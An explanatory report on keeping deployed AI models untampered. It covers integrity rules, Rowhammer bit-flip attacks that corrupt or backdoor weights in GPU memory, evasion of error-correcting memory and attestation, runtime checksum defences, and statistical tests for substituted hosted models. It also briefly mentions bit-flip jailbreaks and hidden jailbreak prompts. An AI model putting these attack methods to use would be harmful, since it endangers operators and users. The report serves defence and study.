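The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Under the code, developers and operators should track, authenticate and control versions of their AI assets, and be able to restore a known good state. Developers should release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. Unusually, the code also names system prompts, and developers should log changes to them. Such a log records edits made through the proper process, so it wouldn't show an edit an intruder made directly on the server. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code in April 2025 and later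 turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Customers can require the standard in a contract, but neither it nor the code specifies how often to compare a deployed file with its reference.

### European law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency or screen job applicants. These systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Their technical measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. The Article doesn't mention digests, signatures or scans.

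The wording fits an outside hacker better than an insider. An administrator who edits the prompt with a valid password is arguably neither a third party nor exploiting a vulnerability, and the same might be true of the employee who changed Grok's prompt. A court could read the wording more broadly, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because the Act separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

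Article 15 places the duty on the system's supplier. The hospital's main duty is to follow the supplier's instructions, which Article 13 requires to include any necessary maintenance and how often to do it. A supplier could therefore tell customers to verify the files every day, and a hospital using a high-risk system would have to comply. This is the clearest way a fixed interval could arise under the Act, though suppliers do not have to set one.

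None of this is binding yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Summarising letters is not a listed use, so Article 15 may not apply to the hospital's model unless it counts as part of a medical device. Since August 2025, a separate duty has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them "adequate" protection against cyberattacks. The Act does not specify whether that includes any particular check on the weights.

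The EU Cyber Resilience Act is more specific about what to protect. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Annex I requires products to protect the integrity of stored and transmitted data, and of "commands, programs and configuration", against changes that the user has not authorised, and to report any corruption. This wording covers nearly everything an attacker might alter, including weights (data), start-up scripts (programs) and chat templates (data, programs or both). Because it depends on the user's authorisation, it also covers insiders better than Article 15 does.

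The Cyber Resilience Act still lets the manufacturer choose the method and frequency, based on a risk assessment. It excludes medical devices, which have their own law, and free software that nobody supplies commercially. A hospital that downloads a free model and builds a service for its own staff is probably not a manufacturer under the Act. If a product covered by the Act is also a high-risk system under the AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer documents this.

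| Text | Files covered | Method named | Interval | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-7 and SI-7(1) | Software, firmware and information that the organisation lists | Integrity verification tools | Start-up, chosen events or a chosen frequency | Binds US federal agencies, and others by contract |
| PCI DSS 11.5.2 | Critical files | Change detection, such as file integrity monitoring | At least weekly | Binds by contract |
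| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Code, models, parameters, configurations, data, tests | Hashes, signatures, checksums, scans | "Continuous", with no number | Advice |
| 2026 supply-chain guidance | Data, models, software | Hashes, signatures, checksums | On retrieval and for each new version | Advice |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Weights, configuration parameters, code, data | Hashes, signatures, access limits | None set | Advice |
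| UK code and ETSI standard | Models, data, prompts and other AI assets | Version control, published hashes, change logs | None set | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The high-risk system as a whole | None; "appropriate" measures | None set | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Data, commands, programs, configuration | None; depends on a risk assessment | None set | Law, from December 2027 |

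### Whether rules should fix an interval

A fixed interval between scans is easy to enforce because an auditor can tell from the logs whether a scan ran every week. Deciding whether a company's measures were "appropriate" takes expert judgement, and the auditor may only look into it after something has gone wrong. A minimum frequency also stops a busy company from putting off the first scan indefinitely. Computing time is a weak objection to a weekly rule, since hashing 140 gigabytes with SHA-256 once a week takes about 0.03% of one processor core's time.

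One scan interval can't suit every file. A weekly scan would miss 99.7% of changes that an intruder makes at a random time and undoes after half an hour, which is long enough for an altered prompt to affect a dozen letters. For the weights, checking at every load matters more than any schedule. A company that has passed its audit with weekly scans may see no reason to scan the prompt more often or check the weights at every load.

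PCI DSS Requirement 11.6.1, as reproduced by SECURITM, deals with altered scripts on payment pages. A business must check these pages at least weekly, or at a frequency it sets through a formal risk analysis. The second option accommodates businesses with unusual systems, but each business writes its own analysis and can use it to justify checking less often than weekly. The Department of Education's rule is stricter because a senior official has to approve each exception.

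A sensible rule for model servers would combine these ideas by requiring a check of every file before the server loads it and setting a maximum interval between checks for files that can take effect without a restart. An operator could exceed that interval only with written approval from someone who doesn't run the server. For prompts and templates, a maximum of one hour would be easy to meet.

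## Changes in memory that file checks do not see

When the hospital's server starts, it copies the weights from disk into main memory, and usually from there into the memory of a graphics card (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. The server may use that copy for weeks to answer requests. If the copy changes, scans of the disk will still pass because the file there is correct.

An intruder with administrator rights can write directly to the memory of a running program. They could make a rank-one edit there, which would vanish at the next restart. Ordinary programs can't write to each other's memory because the operating system and the hardware keep them separate. Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips known since 2014, lets a program get round that separation.

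### How Rowhammer changes a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to open its whole row. If a program makes the chip quickly open the same row thousands of times, charge leaks from cells in nearby rows. The chip regularly restores every cell's charge, but a weak cell may lose too much charge before then, and its bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The attacking program only reads its own data, so no permission check stops it.

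*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found that flipping a bit on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card required opening a row of memory at least 12,300 times within about 22 milliseconds. Many memory chips have a built-in defence that looks for rows being opened unusually often and restores their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found patterns of access that get past it. An attacker also has to find out which cells are weak, since this varies from chip to chip, and then get the victim's data stored in them.

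### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, a number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number m. Its value is normally

(−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e−15</sup> × (1 + m/1,024)

The number 0.5 has exponent bits 01110, so e is 14 and the value is 2<sup>−1</sup>. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which makes e 30 and the value 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768.

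Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains that bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It therefore covers a much wider range of numbers, and the same bit flip does more damage.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in standard 16-bit format | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.5039 |
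| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | About 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

Some models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number to save memory, a practice called quantisation. This limits the damage from flipping a single bit, because flipping even the top bit changes a weight by only half the available range. An attacker usually has to flip several bits to ruin such a model.

### Experiments on models in memory

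*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) attacked twelve 8-bit image- and speech-recognition models by flipping bits in main memory. The models had between 270,000 and 138 million weights, and ran on a computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. Flipping 2 to 24 chosen bits reduced every model to about the level of random guessing. MobileNet-V2, an image-recognition model, needed only two flips, which cut its accuracy from 72.01% to 0.19%. Choosing the bits was essential, since 100 random flips lowered another model's accuracy by less than 1%. The attacker had to know the weights and be able to run an ordinary program on the same machine.

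GPUHammer showed that the attack also works on graphics memory. Lin and colleagues found eight weak cells in the parts of an A6000 graphics card's memory that they tested, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the four cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. A single flip in either one could reduce the share of test images a model recognised from between 57% and 80% to at most 0.12%. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits, and flipping them had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but with one of the cells, eight attempts were enough to ruin the models.

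The attacker in that experiment shared the card with the victim, and the two took turns running ordinary programs. The attack also relied on a memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately, which helped the attacker place the weights on a weak cell. The top exponent bit is in the same position in bfloat16, so these flips should also damage a language model stored in that format, though the researchers did not test one.

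A backdoor is harder to notice than a fault that makes a model get nearly everything wrong, and Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping one bit can be enough to insert one. Their method, OneFlip, targets image classifiers with full-precision weights. The trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.06%. Their conference slides describe earlier methods, which needed tens or even hundreds of flips, as infeasible. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, achieved a similar result with quantised image models, where the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. To use either method through Rowhammer, an attacker would have to know the weights, run a program on the machine that holds them, and find a weak memory cell that can be matched to the right bit.

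In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) went beyond the weights and attacked page tables on an A6000 graphics card. Page tables are the records that determine which parts of the card's memory each program can use. An ordinary program flipped a bit in its own page table and gained read and write access to all of the card's memory. The researchers then changed one branch in the loaded code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the weights would not have detected this change, because the weights were still correct. The researchers also copied a language model's weights from the card and took control of the host computer.

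An attacker with that much access could also make any of the weight edits described earlier, including ones that change a single answer. There is less evidence on language models themselves. The GPUBreach paper cites earlier work that used bit flips on a GPU to jailbreak large language models, making them comply with requests they would normally refuse.

Language models also keep temporary data in memory, including the KV cache, which holds results computed from text the model has already processed. A server can share these results between requests that begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. A bit flip in a shared part can affect many users, even though the weights and the prompt are correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* reports that flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions made the output collapse into obvious nonsense less than 1% of the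 time. Most flips would therefore not be obvious from the output, though many may also be harmless.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000 it appears to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip in a different bit, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and reports a successful repair.

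Error-correcting code (ECC) would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, which flipped only isolated bits. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Many workstation cards therefore have it turned off by default, and GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out cards with ECC off.

A newer attack has weakened the case for relying on ECC alone. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). With ECC off, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. In 387 places, two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two places, three did.

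The researchers then turned ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000 because the other cards were in the cloud. Over several days of attacking four sections of its memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect. A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so with ECC on, most of the errors would cause an outage rather than an unnoticed change.

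It did not always do so in time, because the card continues to run for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. Lin and colleagues used that time to gain administrator rights on the host computer. This worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the main memory that devices can reach, was off. With the undetected error, they succeeded even with the IOMMU on. The attacker needed only to run ordinary programs on the card, but preparing the attack took four days. The targets were again page tables, and the experiments did not test flipping bits in a model's weights.

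GPUThor caused no flips on the newer cards tested, or on those with other types of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's A100. This is encouraging for operators of large models, who often use such cards, but does not prove the cards are immune. The A6000 also looked fairly resistant in 2025, with 16 flips per gigabyte, but a better attack raised the figure to about 114,000 just over a year later.

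Operators should still turn on ECC and monitor its error counts, because a sudden rise in corrected errors can be a sign of an attack in progress. Any alarm based on these counts has to trigger early, because the counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

A server can also check the weights in memory as it uses them. RADAR, which Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed for 8-bit models, divides each layer's weights into groups and adds up the weights in each group. From the sum M it keeps a signature of only two bits:

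⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, so a single such flip always changes the second bit of the signature.

Suppose a group contains the weights 5, −3, 20 and −10. Flipping the top bits of 5 and −3 turns them into −123 and 125.

| Weights in memory | Plain sum | Signature | Sum with secret signs | Signature |
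|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −3, 20, −10 | 12 | 0, 0 | 38 | 0, 0 |
| −123, −3, 20, −10 | −116 | 1, 1 | −90 | 1, 1 |
| −123, 125, 20, −10 | 12 | 0, 0 | −218 | 1, 0 |

The plain sum detects the single change but not the pair, because one weight in the pair falls by 128 and the other rises by 128. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, a step called masking. With the key used in the last two columns, RADAR subtracts the second and fourth weights, so the two changes add up instead of cancelling and the signature differs.

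Masking doesn't remove every blind spot. If the key had given the first two weights the same sign, their changes would still have cancelled. But an attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell which pairs will cancel. RADAR also uses interleaving, which builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing. In a layer of 512 weights with groups of 16, two randomly chosen weights have a 2.9% chance of being in the same group. If they are in different groups, changes to them show up separately.

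HASHTAG computes one short hash for each layer it checks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use the Pearson hash, which processes the weights one byte at a time:

h<sub>i</sub> = T[h<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ x<sub>i</sub>]

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the next byte, ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and T is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. Because no number appears twice in T, changing one byte always changes the final hash. If several bytes change, the hash has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same. HASHTAG reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker can't work out which changes would cancel out.

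| | RADAR | HASHTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Two image classifiers | Six image classifiers |
| Detection | At least 9.5 of every 10 flips, on average | Every attack, after hashing 1 to 5 layers |
| Extra running time | 1.8% and 5.3% | Under 1% |
| Storage for reference values | 5.6 and 8.2 kilobytes | Up to 1.3 kilobytes |

RADAR's paper also claims an overhead of less than 1%, but that figure is for the larger model without interleaving. RADAR is more useful as an alarm than its detection rate suggests, because catching any one of ten flips reveals the attack. In a simulated layer of 512 weights split into groups of 32, all ten flips escaped detection in about 1 in 100,000 trials.

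To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers where an attack would do the most damage to accuracy. It got its perfect score against a test attack that made no attempt to avoid those layers. An attacker who knew which layers it checked could put a one-bit backdoor in another. Hashing every layer would close this gap but take longer.

Neither paper tested a language model. RADAR's larger test model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, and the largest in the HASHTAG tests has roughly 130 million in its usual form, compared with 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of 512 weights, RADAR's signatures for an 8-billion-weight model would take up about 3.9 megabytes. This is tiny compared with the model, but hundreds of times more than the few kilobytes the researchers proposed keeping in protected memory on the processor chip. RADAR's signature would also need redesigning for floating-point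 weights. HASHTAG's Pearson hash has to process bytes in order, so it is poorly suited to GPUs, which get their speed from doing many calculations at once.

Both methods also assume that the attacker can't alter the checking program or its reference values. That was reasonable in 2021, but GPUBreach showed that an attacker can rewrite the code on the card.

### Reloading from a verified file

The simplest remedy for altered weights is to reload them, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar recommend after any alarm. RADAR offers a faster repair that sets every weight in the affected group to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this restored ResNet-18's accuracy to 60.69% after ten bit flips had reduced it from 69.79% to 0.18%. That may be acceptable for a system that can't stop, but a hospital should not keep using a model with zeroed weights when it has a correct copy on disk.

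An operator can also reload the weights at regular intervals without waiting for an alarm. A daily reload removes any alteration in memory within a day, just as a daily scan finds any lasting change on disk. A second server can take over while the weights load.

The new copy has to come from the verified file. Operating systems keep recently used files in main memory to speed up later reads, and the cached copy may also contain a flipped bit. Hashing the data during loading, as described for start-up checks, would reveal the change. Restarting the whole machine clears the cached copy and any altered code in the card's memory.

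Reloading the model destroys the evidence of an attack, so the server should first hash the copy it is about to discard. Loading programs often rearrange or convert weights for the GPU, and the changed copy won't match the publisher's digest. The operator can record a digest of the card's copy right after a verified load and compare later digests with it. The A6000 can read its memory at up to 768 gigabytes per second, so reading a 16-gigabyte model takes a fraction of a second, though hashing adds to that. An attacker who controls the card could still falsify the result.

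Reloading does not repair the weak cells, so an attacker who still has access can flip the same bits again. With ECC off, GPUThor took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes to find a usable flip and take over a card, which is much shorter than any practical interval between reloads.

### How likely such attacks are

For most operators, ordinary file tampering, such as editing the system prompt, is a much more likely threat than Rowhammer. It needs only write access, which attackers gained at Amazon and Ultralytics through stolen tokens and poorly protected build systems. All the Rowhammer results come from researchers' own experiments. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would have to run a program on the right card, find suitable weak memory cells and, to plant a backdoor, know the weights in advance.

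The risk is greatest when strangers share a GPU, as some cloud services allow. Operators can avoid this by renting a whole card or using one that gives each customer a separate section of memory. Confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in protected memory, also reserves the whole card for one customer. Lin and colleagues expected both arrangements to block GPUHammer's attack on another customer's data but did not test them.

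A hospital that runs only its own software on its own server is less exposed, but a malicious pickle file or a compromised package could still let an attacker run code there. That code normally has only the permissions of the program that loaded it. On a vulnerable card, the attacker could use Rowhammer to gain full control of the server, then alter the files, the scanner and the logs without flipping any more bits.

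## Checking a model on a machine that someone else runs

Suppose the hospital gives up its own server and rents the same model from a hosting company. It can no longer hash the files or inspect the memory itself. It can ask the company for a digest, but a dishonest host can return the correct digest while serving a different model (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018, *VerIDeep*). An auditor who can only query a model has the same problem, as does the owner of a sensor installed where strangers can open it.

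Hosts also have a financial reason to switch models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that advertises a model with 405 billion weights but serves one with 70 billion, or a quantised copy that takes less memory. A host may also reroute requests to another version during busy periods without meaning harm. If an intruder has altered the weights, the host may not know it.

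### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation relies on a private key inside the processor, for which the manufacturer issues a certificate. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and keeps out of reach of other software, including the administrator's. In a typical design, the check has seven steps:

1. The processor hashes the first program it loads into the protected memory.
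2. That program hashes every other file before using it, including the serving software and the weights.
3. The processor adds each digest to a running record, called the measurement.
4. The verifier sends a new random number.
5. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the program has just created in protected memory.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects from published digests.
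7. The verifier uses the program's public key to encrypt its requests.

If M is the current measurement and d is the next digest, the processor replaces M with

M′ = H(M, d)

where H is a hash function. Software can add to this record but can't erase anything from it without restarting the protected environment. An intruder could alter the first program to report false digests for the weights, but the processor has already hashed that program, so the measurement would still be wrong.

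The random number stops a host from replaying an old signature. The encryption in the last step stops the host from using one genuine machine to pass the checks and a different one to answer the hospital's requests.

The comparison in step 6 works only if someone has published the expected measurement. A publisher's signed manifest can supply the digests of the weights, but the hospital also needs to know what the serving software does. Cai and colleagues conclude that this software should be open source. If the host keeps the code secret, the hospital can tell whether the software has changed since last month, but not whether it was acceptable then.

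### Confidential computing on graphics processors

Large models need graphics processors, so the protection has to extend to those too. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell cards, under the name confidential computing. The card signs a measurement of its own firmware and settings, and a protected program on the main processor checks that measurement before sending the card any data. The card doesn't check which model it is running, so the protected program has to hash the weights.

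Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama-3-8B on one H100 card, with and without the protection.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 |

A busy host loses about 3% of its output, the figure Cai and colleagues consider most important to hosts. On an otherwise idle machine, a doctor would wait about 3.0 seconds for a 300-token summary instead of 2.6. Neither slowdown is a strong reason to refuse attestation, though the experiment did not cover a model spread over several cards.

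In June 2024 Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its customers' phones and laptops. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a public log that it can only add to, and the user's device sends a request only to servers whose signed measurement appears in the log. Apple therefore can't give one customer a special version of the software without leaving public evidence. The customer still has to trust Apple a great deal, because Apple designs the processor, writes the software and runs the service.

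### What a load-time measurement leaves out

The measurement records what the program hashed at loading. It doesn't change if someone later exploits a flaw in the serving software, or if a bit flips in memory. Asking for a new attestation every hour doesn't help, because the processor signs the same measurement again with a new random number.

The measurement also leaves out anything the program uses without hashing. If the server fetches its system prompt from a database or accepts new adapters while running, the host can change the model's behaviour and still pass the check. The hospital should therefore ask for a list of what the measured program can load later. Ideally, the program would accept only prompts and adapters with a valid signature.

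Cai and colleagues describe attestation as moving trust from the host to the hardware manufacturer. This is true as long as nobody can extract the processor's key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts it. They put a recording device between the processor and a DDR5 memory module, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processor's encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled bytes, so the researchers could recognise values and work out secret keys. With Intel's attestation keys they could forge attestations, and they showed that a host could use these to run work outside NVIDIA's protection while appearing to run it inside. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted the older DDR4 memory, and Battering RAM needed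 only about $50 of parts.

The TEE.fail attacker has to open the machine and control its operating system. An intruder on the internet can't open the machine, but the hosting company and some of its staff can do both. Intel and AMD say that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Attestation therefore protects the hospital well against remote intruders and hosts that don't tamper with their own hardware, but much less against a host that does. An attacker can also use a stolen key to sign for a machine that has no protection at all. The hospital can limit this by accepting only processors that a trusted data centre has registered.

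### Signing each answer

A successful attestation doesn't give the hospital proof of which model wrote a particular summary. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes that the server sign every answer. The signature would cover the digests of the request, answer and weights, plus the time and a number the server never reuses. A separate signed record would tie the signing key to one deployment of the model and include the processor's attestation.

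Such signatures would reveal whether anyone had altered an answer on its way to the hospital. They would also help investigators after an incident, because each stored summary would identify the weights that supposedly produced it. But if the answer arrives a few words at a time, the main signature comes at the end, so a doctor may read the text before the program has verified it.

The weights digest in each signature is only the host's claim unless the hardware confirms that the key belongs to a program running those weights. Sharif's record has a field for this confirmation, but the proposed verification procedure has no step for checking it. Someone who followed the procedure exactly could accept a correctly signed answer from the wrong model. The proposal is also at an early stage. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet,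 as a draft dated 31 March 2026 and valid only until 2 October.

### Test inputs that react to small changes

If the host doesn't offer attestation, the hospital has to judge the model by its answers. Ordinary test questions rarely reveal a small alteration, so researchers have looked for inputs that do. Most of this work has been on image classifiers, which return a label such as "stop sign".

VerIDeep uses what He and colleagues call sensitive samples. The idea is easiest to see in a model that multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.50. If someone changes the weight to 0.51, an input of 1 gives 0.51 instead of 0.50, while an input of 100 gives 51 instead of 50. The larger input makes the same alteration a hundred times more visible. For a real model with outputs f<sub>i</sub> and weights w<sub>j</sub>, the owner looks for the input x that maximises

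S(x) = Σ (∂f<sub>i</sub>/∂w<sub>j</sub>)²

where the sum covers every output and every chosen weight. Each term measures how fast an output changes when one weight does. The owner starts from a real photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase S, stopping before the picture looks unnatural. The owner then records the original model's answers and later compares them with the host's.

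One picture can't test every weight. If a neuron outputs zero for that picture, changing the connections out of it doesn't affect the answer. VerIDeep therefore generates many samples and picks a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one example with a face-recognition model, ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. An attacker who changed only connections out of the other 800 would not have altered any of the ten answers.

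The table gives detection rates when the host returns only its top label. The other two models recognise traffic signs and everyday objects.

| Model | Alteration | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, faces | Backdoor | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 7-layer network, traffic signs | Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 7-layer network, traffic signs | Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
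| 7-layer network, objects | Weights cut from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Testing with two ordinary pictures detected the first traffic-sign attack only 10.6% of the time, so the choice of inputs makes a large difference. The paper's claim of over 99% detection with fewer than ten queries is based on these results and does not extend to every possible change. When He and colleagues randomly altered 1% of the weights of a one-layer face-recognition model, detection was above 95%, and the random changes were probably large compared with the weights.

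He and colleagues also calculated S only for the weights in the last layer, on the grounds that all existing attacks changed that layer. This is no longer true, because rank-one edits of language models change a single matrix in a middle layer. A sample might still reveal such an edit through its effect on later layers, but the method does not select samples for that purpose.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, look for inputs near a decision boundary, where the model almost gives a different label. A small change to the weights moves the boundary, which may change the label of an input close to it. One of their methods alters real pictures just enough to change their labels. Another keeps the test pictures whose labels change when the owner adds small random amounts to the weights. The simplest method generates pictures of random black and white pixels, and needs no access to the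 original model to do so.

If each input has probability p of changing label after an alteration, and the inputs behave independently, the number needed for a detection probability of c is

s = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For 99% detection, the owner needs 7 inputs if p is 50%, but 459 if p is 1%. In tests on models that read handwritten digits, ordinary pictures changed label less than 2% of the time for most alterations. Pictures near a boundary did so up to 86% of the time. For one backdoor, the random black-and-white pictures changed label 45.6% of the time and ordinary ones 5.2%, so ten of each would detect it about 99.8% and 42% of the time.

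Le Merrer and Trédan also looked for the point where their method fails. They set all weights below a threshold to zero and raised the threshold from zero in steps of 0.001. At 0.003, the model's accuracy on all 10,000 test pictures stayed the same even though its weights had changed. At 0.004, accuracy fell by 0.02%, but the chosen inputs still did not reveal the change. They then tried five larger image models, with 4 million to 144 million weights, and again found a threshold below which the inputs did not reveal the change.

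VerIDeep requires the owner to have the original model and be able to calculate its derivatives, while TamperNN's simplest method requires only the picture format. VerIDeep needed fewer queries in its tests, but the two papers used different models and alterations, so the figures don't show that it is better. Both assume that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same input. That would rule out false alarms, but hosted language models don't always answer consistently.

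### Why identical language models give different answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random. A customer can often turn this off by asking for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Cai and colleagues used greedy decoding to test Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 questions. The answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

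The likely cause is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on the card, the software and how many other customers' requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

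A verifier can't treat every different answer as evidence of tampering, but any tolerance for harmless differences can also let some tampering go undetected. Some hosts return the probability of each token, which helps a little because these probabilities react to small changes in the weights. Cai and colleagues consider comparing them the strongest software check, but found that they also vary between graphics cards and software versions. A host can also stop providing them.

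### Statistical tests for substituted models

Since single answers are unreliable, recent tests compare many answers from the host with many from a trusted copy of the model. The tester needs the original weights, so an outsider can run these tests only on openly downloadable models. The host and the trusted copy must also use the same settings.

Simpler methods fail to detect quantised copies. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers told originals from 8-bit copies with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work either, because a quantised copy usually gives the original's name and a system prompt can instruct it to give a different one. Benchmark scores were too close to be useful. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.

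In 2024, Irena Gao and colleagues proposed a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If A is the average similarity between two of the trusted copy's answers, B the average between two of the host's and C the average between one from each, the test calculates

MMD² = A + B − 2C

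If all three averages are 12, the result is 0. If answers from different sides match in only 9 places on average, the result is 6. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sides and recalculates. The verifier raises an alarm only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one.

Cai and colleagues tried this test on 8-bit copies with 25 prompts. For smaller models, the test detected the copy less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but a host could defeat it by mixing answers from the copy with answers from the original model. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

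*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the host only once. The verifier sends the host 100 different prompts and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy. The verifier then uses the trusted copy to score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each token was. For each prompt, the verifier calculates the percentile of the host's answer among the 100 trusted ones. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its percentile is 0.73.

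If the host runs the right model, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To check this, the verifier sorts the n percentiles from r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub> and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r<sub>i</sub>)²

Four evenly spread percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02, the lowest possible value, while four bunched near the top (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) give 0.61. The verifier raises an alarm if a value at least as large as the one it gets would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

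The next table compares the rank test with MMD, each using 100 queries to the host. Each figure is the chance of detection, averaged over the share of requests that the host diverts to the substitute, from none to all. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| What the host substitutes | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
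| 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.892–0.895 | 0.766–0.802 |

The rank test is good at detecting large changes in behaviour, such as those caused by a hidden prompt that removes the model's restrictions. It also detected models that Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned on 500 examples, even after a single pass through the data. It is hardly any use for detecting 8-bit copies. A backdoor or a single false fact would probably be even harder to detect, because it may not change the answers to ordinary prompts.

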